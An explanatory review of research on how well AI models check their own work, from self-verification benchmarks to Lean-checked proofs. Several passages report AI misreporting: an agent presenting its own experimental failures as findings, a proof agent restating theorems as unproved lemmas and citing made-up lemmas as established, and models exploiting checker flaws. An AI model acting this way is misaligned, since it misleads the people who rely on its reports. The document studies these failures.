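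The size of these effects may not carry over to other subjects. In a sample of tests, five of the models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more wrong answers on medical images than on ordinary ones. But there is evidence of the same tendency in text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, evaluated 37 open-weight models on nine tests of logic, mathematics and knowledge. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if a system kept generating answers until a judge accepted one. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Neither study included the strongest commercial models, so current frontier models could be much more or less lenient towards their own mistakes than the models tested.

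### Training a model to verify itself

Reinforcement learning has changed self-checking since 2023, partly by making it part of the first attempt. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that a separate check adds little for the newer models because those models have already checked their work. The model is also likely to have trouble seeing an error that survived its first check.

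Such phrases do not prove that a check works. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most of this apparent checking had little effect on the final answer. They trained models directly on judging their own mathematics:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one.
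2. The researchers discard unusable outputs and problems that the model never solved. They then select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that a model cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.
3. The model sees a problem and one of its own solutions and gives a verdict. Training rewards it for a correct verdict and never for solving a problem.

The table compares this with ordinary training, which rewards only correct solutions. It shows averages over six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

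| Parameters | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, and they wrote much less. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better-timed checks. To test this, they inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue. The model trained to check recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained to solve.

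Training a model to solve problems often did little to improve its checking. When judging solutions written by another model, the smallest model was right 46% of the time both before training and after learning to solve, but 62% of the time after learning to check. The largest model benefited almost equally from both kinds of training. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 69% after learning to solve and to 70% after learning to check.

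Shorter reasoning may also lower accuracy on hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% of the 2025 AIME problems when trained to check and 18.1% when trained only to solve. When its training alternated between the two, it solved 17.7% and had the best overall average, 40.3%.

After training, adding the smallest model's verdicts to a vote among its answers improved accuracy on three of four tests and left the fourth unchanged. Before training, the same step lowered the score on one test by 3.6 points. All of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models far smaller than current commercial ones. The trained model checks its work alone, but it learned to do so from an outside check against known answers.

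### Checking and revising programs in parallel

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, built a larger system for competitive programming around Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance. They too began by training the model to check programs. It judged about 160,000 candidate programs that the researchers had already tested by running them, and it earned a reward for each correct verdict. After training, the model used about 10,000 tokens per verdict to trace the program's execution and look for inputs that would make it fail.

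Before the model was trained to check programs, it accepted about 96% of correct programs, but only 78% of the programs it accepted were correct. Training raised that 78% to 89%. When the researchers then trained this model to write programs, it reached about 38% accuracy on hard contest problems. A model that had not been trained to check programs levelled off at about 33% with a similar number of tokens.

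For the full system, the researchers went back to the model trained only to check and had it practise writing, checking and revising together. The finished system works on each problem in up to 16 parallel threads, each with up to 16 rounds:

1. The proposer sees the problem and writes a program.
2. Eight independent calls to the judge each see the problem and the program, and give a verdict with reasons. If all eight accept the program, the thread stops.
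3. Otherwise, the software picks one of the negative verdicts at random. The reviser sees the problem, the program and the reasons in that verdict, and writes a new program for the judge.
4. When every thread has finished, the system submits the program with the most positive verdicts from any thread or round. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds, because revision can spoil a correct program.

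The system keeps every version and the judge picks one in the last step, so a bad revision does harm only if the judge picks it over the correct program it replaced.

The system never runs the official tests before submitting. On 456 contest problems, one attempt of about 60,000 tokens succeeded about 34% of the time. The researchers then added rounds and threads:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
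|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel attempts without revision | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread with revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread with revision, longer | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads with revision | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision used tokens more efficiently than independent attempts because the model could write each new program to address a specific criticism. The score levelled off at about 55% in a single thread, and adding threads raised it by another six points while using about 15 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored about 46% on the same problems.

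The judge's skill was the main limit on accuracy. In a test with eight threads and no revision, choosing a program based on one verdict for each gave 43% accuracy, and using eight verdicts for each gave 48%. A perfect judge would have reached 54%. The full system reached 61%, which a perfect judge could have matched by choosing from 16 independent attempts by the underlying model. Those attempts would have used only about a million tokens.

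Learning to check also barely extended the range of problems the model could solve. It raised the success rate of a single attempt from about 20% to 26%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed at about 57–59%. Training in writing programs then raised that share to 73%. Learning to check seems to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

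### Separating the search for errors from their validation

Programs have tests that can label training examples, but many research proofs do not, so people have to review them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed OSVerify to reduce that work. It aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a small share, such as 5%, of the valid ones. The design assumes that finding an error in a long proof is harder than deciding whether a specific objection is right:

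1. The software asks the model to divide the proof into two parts, and then divide each part again if it is still long enough.
2. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part. It always sees the problem and the full proof, and is told only where to concentrate.
3. A validator sees the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system repeats this 16 times for each proposed error.
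4. The proof's score is the highest number of "serious" votes that any one error receives. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

The threshold matters because the proposer is meant to raise many objections, and some will be false. If the validator accepts even one false objection, a valid proof is rejected.

The main tests used gpt-oss-120b for both jobs. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The comparison method took 16 votes on the whole proof.

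| Test | Votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs left for people to review by 46%, and by 57% after the researchers trained the validator on examples of proposed errors. A model that could see the reference solution labeled the proposed errors in invalid proofs, but the validator did not have access to that solution.

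Whole-proof voting still did worse than OSVerify when it was given more votes. In one test, increasing the votes from 16 to 64 changed the share of invalid Putnam proofs rejected from 41% to 40%, as would be expected when the same errors recur across votes. OSVerify also did better when both methods used the same number of tokens.

The threshold for these results was chosen on the same proofs used for scoring, which favours both methods. In a fairer test, Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 other valid proofs, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid ones. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid Putnam proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting on whole proofs could meet the target only by accepting every proof.

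The proofs came from people and various other models, so these tests show the value of dividing the checking work but don't measure how well the method catches a model's own mistakes. The researchers also used OSVerify with stronger commercial models on current research. It found errors in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the errors, but the main conclusions still held after they were corrected. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

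### A second look or a longer first attempt

A system could spend its checking tokens on a longer first attempt instead. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the two uses with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. In one setup, the model made a first attempt of up to 4,096 tokens, then reviewed it in a second call with the same limit. In that call, the model saw the problem and its attempt, carried out at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the equations, and changed the answer only if a check failed. In the other setup, the model made a single attempt of up to 8,192 tokens.

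Their counts of repaired and spoiled answers give the two rates in the revision formula when the model checks every answer:

| Test | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (d) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 59.0% | 46% | 3.7% | +16.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.4% | 19% | 1.3% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 76.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | −4.2 |

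The large gain on MATH500 came mostly from first attempts that had run out of tokens before finishing, which made up 45% of the total. On GSM8K, checking raised accuracy from 16% to 53% on the 38 attempts that had reached the token limit, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 that had finished.

Dip and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide which answers to check. On MATH500, it selected 48% of the answers. Accuracy was 76.3%, about the same as when every answer was checked (75.5%), and the share of all answers that went from right to wrong fell from 2.2% to 1.0%. A much simpler rule, based on signs such as whether the attempt had reached its limit, achieved 75.9%.

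The longer first attempt reached 76.0% with 5,124 tokens per problem, compared with 7,104 for selective checking. On GSM8K, the two methods were again about equally accurate, at 94.5%, and the longer attempt used fewer tokens. It also used slightly fewer than the short attempt, because the model more often finished without an extra call to extract an answer. On CommonsenseQA, a vote among five attempts raised accuracy to 78.4%, using about five times the compute of one attempt.

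A limit of 4,096 tokens is very low for a current reasoning model. With a higher limit, the model would have fewer unfinished answers to complete on a second look. By contrast, first attempts by Zhang and colleagues' programming system already averaged 60,000 tokens, and training the model to write much longer ones had become too expensive. Checking and revising let the system keep improving without longer single attempts.

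## Whether larger and better-trained models are better checkers

Many experiments on self-checking used small models, so some of the failures might disappear in larger or better-trained ones. A developer can use compute to train a stronger model or to let a weaker one do more work on each question. Researchers have measured how far one use can replace the other when a model writes answers. There is less evidence on checking, and it does not show that checking improves steadily with model size.

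### Trading model size against inference compute

Snell and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that a small model with well-allocated inference compute can match a much larger one on problems the small model already solves some of the time. They took the trained models as given, whereas *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* presents a method for choosing a model's size, the amount of training text and the number of attempts together.

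It starts from a standard formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and researchers fit the other constants to data. The new version adds a term, G/k^γ, which shrinks as the number of attempts, k, grows. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and k attempts take about 2Nk operations for each token of output. A model half the size can therefore train on twice as much text and make twice as many attempts with the same amount of computation.

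Developers have often followed a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which ignores the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Including that compute favours much smaller models trained on much more text. One comparison gave two models the same compute for training and the same compute for attempts. The model that followed the usual rule had 455 million parameters, trained on about 9 billion tokens and could make two attempts. The other had 37 million parameters, trained on about 115 billion tokens and could make 27 attempts. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, coverage was 27.3% for the larger model and 49.9% for the smaller one. Small models with long training also did better on the other seven tasks.

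All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The scores measure coverage, the share of questions for which at least one attempt was correct, rather than the accuracy of a final answer. To answer 27.3% of the LAMBADA questions correctly, a system using the small model would have to pick the correct answer in about 55% of the cases where it had produced one. The formula leaves out the cost of picking. A developer who uses a smaller model with more attempts therefore depends more on a good verifier. With a poor verifier, a single attempt by a stronger model may be the better option, as it was for mathematics in the SELF-POT comparison.

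### Size and verification accuracy

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested self-verification in eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model solved 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense, then judged its own solutions. The paper reports recall, the share of wrong answers that a model flags, and specificity, the share of right answers that it accepts. If accepting an answer counts as a positive, specificity is the true-positive rate, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus recall.

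The table converts their results to acceptance rates. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

| Model | First answers correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 24% | 43% | 23% | 37% |
| Llama 8B | 33% | 77% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 70B | 62% | 91% | 58% | 72% |
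| Qwen 7B | 48% | 95% | 85% | 51% |
| Qwen 14B | 57% | 97% | 79% | 62% |
| Qwen 32B | 62% | 95% | 57% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 58% | 89% | 15% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 63% | 92% | 12% | 93% |

The larger Llama models accepted more of both their right and their wrong answers. From the 3-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, the share of wrong answers caught (recall) fell from 77% to 42%, while the share of right answers accepted (specificity) rose from 43% to 91%. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, was 60% for the 3-billion model, 68% for the 8-billion model and about 67% for the 70-billion model, so the largest model was no better than the 8-billion one at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The answers it accepted were more often correct mainly because more of its initial answers were correct.

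Larger models were better checkers within the other two families, but the differences between families were much bigger. Llama 70B and gpt-oss-120B solved almost the same share of problems, yet 28% of the answers that Llama 70B accepted were wrong, compared with 7% for gpt-oss-120B. Even gpt-oss-20B was a far better checker than Llama 70B.

The ranking also depends on how a model checks. In a second method, the model wrote questions about its solution and answered each one without seeing the solution. This raised the share of errors caught from 21% to 52% for Qwen 14B, but only from 42% to 43% for Llama 70B. With this method, Llama 8B caught 76% of its errors, though it also rejected about a third of its correct answers.

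Larger models had a more consistent advantage in finding a mistake once they knew there was one. Samanta and colleagues told models that a solution was wrong and asked them to find the first wrong step. Llama 3B chose a step after the first error 49% of the time, Llama 70B 33% of the time and gpt-oss-120B 8% of the time. Three Claude models determined where the first error was, and they may sometimes have been wrong. Finding the right step mattered because a model that restarted from before the first error was on average 2.7 times as likely to reach a correct answer as one that kept the error.

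When the models had to check, locate and repair errors without help, gpt-oss-20B gained about 16 percentage points and gpt-oss-120B about 22. None of the other six gained more than four. Using more tokens on verification did not make up for weaker checking. Llama 8B used about 17,800 per problem and gained 1.5 points, while gpt-oss-120B used about 10,200. Some of the gpt-oss gain may come from extra time to reason, since gpt-oss-120B's first solutions averaged only about 500 tokens.

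### Knowing which answers to trust

A system can also use a verifier's confidence score to decide when to decline to answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model chose an answer and was then prompted to say whether that answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "True" as the next token, compared with "False".

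Phalod then measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The baseline score was the average probability the model had given to the tokens of its chosen answer, which requires no extra call.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, self-verification raised this figure from 55.5% to 88.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. It also lowered the model's error rate from about 36% to 14% when the model answers the questions it is most confident about first and the error rate is averaged over all possible cutoffs. But the same check made confidence scores worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model of similar size trained on the outputs of a reasoning model.

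The results were poorer on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 59% to 67%, while the DeepSeek model fell from 61% to 49%, about the same as guessing. TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell to 36%, which means it tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. A misconception that produces a wrong answer can also make that answer look right on review. Another score that takes no extra compute, which adds up the token probabilities instead of averaging them, was often more useful than asking the model to judge its answer.

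These results show that neither size nor reasoning training guarantees a useful confidence score. They are weaker evidence about reasoning models in normal use, because the models had to give a verdict in a single token, without writing out any reasoning first.

### When a stronger generator makes a verifier less reliable

In both experiments, each model judged its own answers. A larger model may therefore miss more of its errors because they are harder to spot, even if it is better than a smaller model at spotting any given error.

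Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which 80 are careless and 20 are subtle. A verifier accepts 5% of the careless ones and 60% of the subtle ones, so it accepts 16 mistakes, a false-positive rate of 16%. A stronger model then corrects 70 of the careless mistakes and five of the subtle ones. The same verifier accepts about 9.5 of the remaining 25, which raises its false-positive rate to 38%.

The verifier looks more than twice as bad, but fewer mistakes get past it. The user is better off as long as the stronger model only removes mistakes. The user could be worse off if the stronger model also makes new mistakes that are more persuasive than the old ones, for example by supporting a false claim with a detailed and mostly correct argument.

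Writing the precision ceiling in terms of odds shows when this outweighs the benefit of a better generator. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If p is the success rate of one attempt, then

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

If the true-positive rate stays the same, a stronger generator lowers the ceiling when it raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor than it raises the odds of a correct attempt. For example, if a model is right 30% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, the ceiling is 89%. If a stronger model is right 60% of the time but the verifier accepts 40% of its wrong answers, the ceiling falls to 77%.

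Iyengar's comparison of software tests measures this directly, because the tests stayed the same and only the model writing the programs changed. The false-positive rate was about 21 times as high for GPT-4o's programs as for those of the much weaker Vicuna-7B. If the weaker model's programs were right 10% of the time, the stronger model's would have to be right about 70% of the time to keep the ceiling the same. These tests were short lists of examples, so the factor could be quite different for a model that checks programs by reading the code.

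### TASTE

Many judgements can't be settled by a test. For example, it may take months of work to find out whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make this kind of judgement about AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in answer to research questions. For each question, four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers reported strong confidence. A model sees both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

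Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by comparing these preferences with scores from the other pair of researchers who had considered the same question. The preferences and scores agreed 77% of the time. Agreement before discussion was only 53%, so the filtering and discussion were important. Some early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within the range expected from guessing. General ability was a poor predictor of agreement here. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, only four points below GPT-6 Astra.

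Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. They think future models could do as well as people.

With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A model that guessed would reach 60% about one time in 25, so if many models guessed, the best of them could easily score that high. The gap between the models and the human estimate is large enough to take seriously, but the benchmark cannot rank the models reliably. It also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better.

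### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested a broader range of judgement by giving models its own staff's work. The first round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

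In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. They point out that a 65% score is still a failed task, because a person has to find and fix what is wrong. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion could be wrong even if the calculation was correct, because the mistake was in the design of the experiment.

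*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Jin and colleagues measured similar leniency in small models, but the models Hong tested include some of the strongest commercial ones. Hong also found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts. A larger budget for revision has little effect when a model judges its first attempt good enough.

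Another Epoch test used a measured result instead of a grader's opinion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe agents that tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper, which the agents had not seen. The best agents achieved 15% of that technique's improvement after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

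### Gains in solving hard tasks

Newer models solve hard tasks much more reliably than older ones, as AISI's study also showed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude this from METR's tests of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that the capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Some of the clearest improvements are in games. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared. GPT-6 Astra later had a near-perfect run, using software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. In that run, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

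A game responds to every move, so it can reveal a mistake that the model would not have noticed by itself. Factual errors test a model's own judgement more directly, and these have also declined. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then revised the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and kept changing them. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 7 to 8 points lower in both of these versions.

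Better first answers can improve a system even if its checking stays the same, as happened with the larger Llama models. Epoch has removed one basic chart-making task from its test because Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try.

### Compute and better methods

Newer models often differ from older ones in both training compute and training methods, so an improvement over time does not show which was responsible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

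Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, compares this loss with scores on a general capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

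These comparisons separate initial training from what came after it, but they don't separate compute from methods, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and o1 does much more reasoning per question than GPT-4o. Kaplan considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so developers may need a great deal of it to find the better methods.

Experiments that hold model size fixed give clearer evidence about checking. The smallest model that Chen and colleagues tested became a better checker when they rewarded it during training for judging solutions, but not when they rewarded it for solving problems.

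## Checks that do not depend on the model's opinion

Even gpt-oss-120B, the best self-checker of the eight models that Samanta and colleagues tested, accepted 12% of its own wrong answers. An outside check can do much better. It can find one reliable result among thousands of unreliable attempts, but only if someone can state the claim in a form the check can test.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. In 2015 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as π(k(k + 1)) + π(m(m + 1)/2), where k and m are positive whole numbers. An AI agent refuted this for $41 by showing that 51,156 can also be written in only one way, with k = 16 and m = 1,119, which give 58 + 51,098. A program can find this by trying every pair in a limited range. The agent also proved that its program counts correctly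 and that no pair outside the range could work, so readers don't have to trust the program.

### How a formal proof search works

The agent wrote its proof in Lean, a proof assistant from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof. A core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's rules. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed.

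A search starts from a file containing the theorem's statement and the word "sorry", a placeholder for the missing proof. Suppose the theorem is that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n ≥ 0.

1. The model proposes a proof by induction. It has to show that the claim holds for 0, and that if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. For the second part, the model tries a tactic that does simple arithmetic.
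2. Lean accepts the first part and returns an error for the second, with the goal that remains: (k + 1)(k + 2) is even, given that k(k + 1) is even.
3. The model adds a line stating that (k + 1)(k + 2) equals k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1), and tries the tactic again.
4. Lean confirms the equation and accepts that both terms on the right are even. No goals remain and the file no longer contains "sorry", so the search ends.

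*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to a research problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system worked on number 125 in a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem involves two sets: numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. It asks, roughly, whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

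The model guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline with several lemmas. It passed them to AlphaProof, a system trained to prove Lean statements, which proved the easier ones but failed on the one containing the main difficulty. The model then split that lemma into smaller claims, including one that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together and another about the gaps between sums near those powers. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved every piece.

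### Why a very low false-positive rate matters

Suppose that each attempt at a hard theorem has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. A judge that accepts every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones will accept about 500 wrong proofs for each correct one, so only about 0.2% of the proofs it accepts will be correct, however many attempts are made. With a checker that accepts every correct proof and no wrong ones, the success rate is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, which is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. The failed attempts use compute but do no other harm.

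Checking each step also helps within a single long proof. If a model gets each of 500 steps right 99% of the time, the whole proof is correct less than 1% of the time. If Lean checks every step and the model retries each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the whole proof is correct 95% of the time.

The checker's false-positive rate has to stay low even when a model searches for weaknesses. A model that makes thousands of attempts may find a flaw by accident, and training that rewards accepted proofs may teach it to exploit one. Adamczewski therefore let agents work in one isolated environment, compiled their proofs in a second and checked them in a third. The final check rejects a proof if the agent has changed the theorem, redefined one of its terms or added an unapproved axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof).

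### Erdős problems and integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their strongest agent 353 open Erdős problems already stated in Lean. It solved nine, including two questions that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. That figure excludes the money spent on the 344 problems the agent failed to solve, and the researchers say that finding the tractable ones was itself a significant expense. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

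In the strongest agent, several copies of the model share partial proofs, other models rank these proofs, and AlphaProof fills gaps. The basic agent alternates between the model and Lean, with no communication between copies. Both agents solved all nine Erdős problems. The strongest agent was two to five times cheaper on two hard problems but about twice as expensive on the others. The comparison covers only problems that the strongest agent had already solved, so the basic agent might have solved some that the strongest agent missed. Versions of the basic agent with smaller models solved none of the nine, and neither did AlphaProof alone.

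In its failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. On several problems, it relied on lemmas it had made up but described as established results. A reader might miss either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean both leave a visible "sorry" where the proof is missing.

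Adamczewski later gave the same 492 OEIS conjectures to simple agents, with a $50 limit per conjecture. The agent using Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the improvement may have little to do with the simpler design. Successful runs cost about $10 on average. If every failed run used its full $50, the total cost would be about $127 per resolved conjecture.

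The share resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. With a $200 limit, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100. Returns diminish, as they do with larger thinking budgets, but the extra spending does not increase the number of invalid proofs accepted.

The cost has fallen much further on problems with known solutions. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free service for Lean proofs that spends $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts, on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. NEAR AI has reported the same cost, the lowest from any other developer. Reported costs for the other systems that solve at least 99% of the set range from $3.52 to $74 per problem.

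### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to check by reading.

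A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file, which contains every step of the proof.
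3. The code proves the right theorem. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, and Lean's kernel has had such a bug. Checkers written by different people in different languages are less likely to share a flaw than repeated calls to one model.

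Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking it was quick, taking three minutes and 15 seconds with the fastest checker on 64 processor threads and 28 minutes with another on 80. The checks also covered four other theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. The checks do not explain the proof's ideas, which mathematicians still have to extract from the code.

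### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much compute as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking.

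OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. A Lean proof containing such an error would normally fail to compile.

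A manuscript can come with Lean code that does not cover its main result. Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript presents a claimed proof by OpenAI's model of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. For many of the other theorems, nobody had yet run all the checks later applied to the Riemann hypothesis, though Xena had no reason to expect failures.

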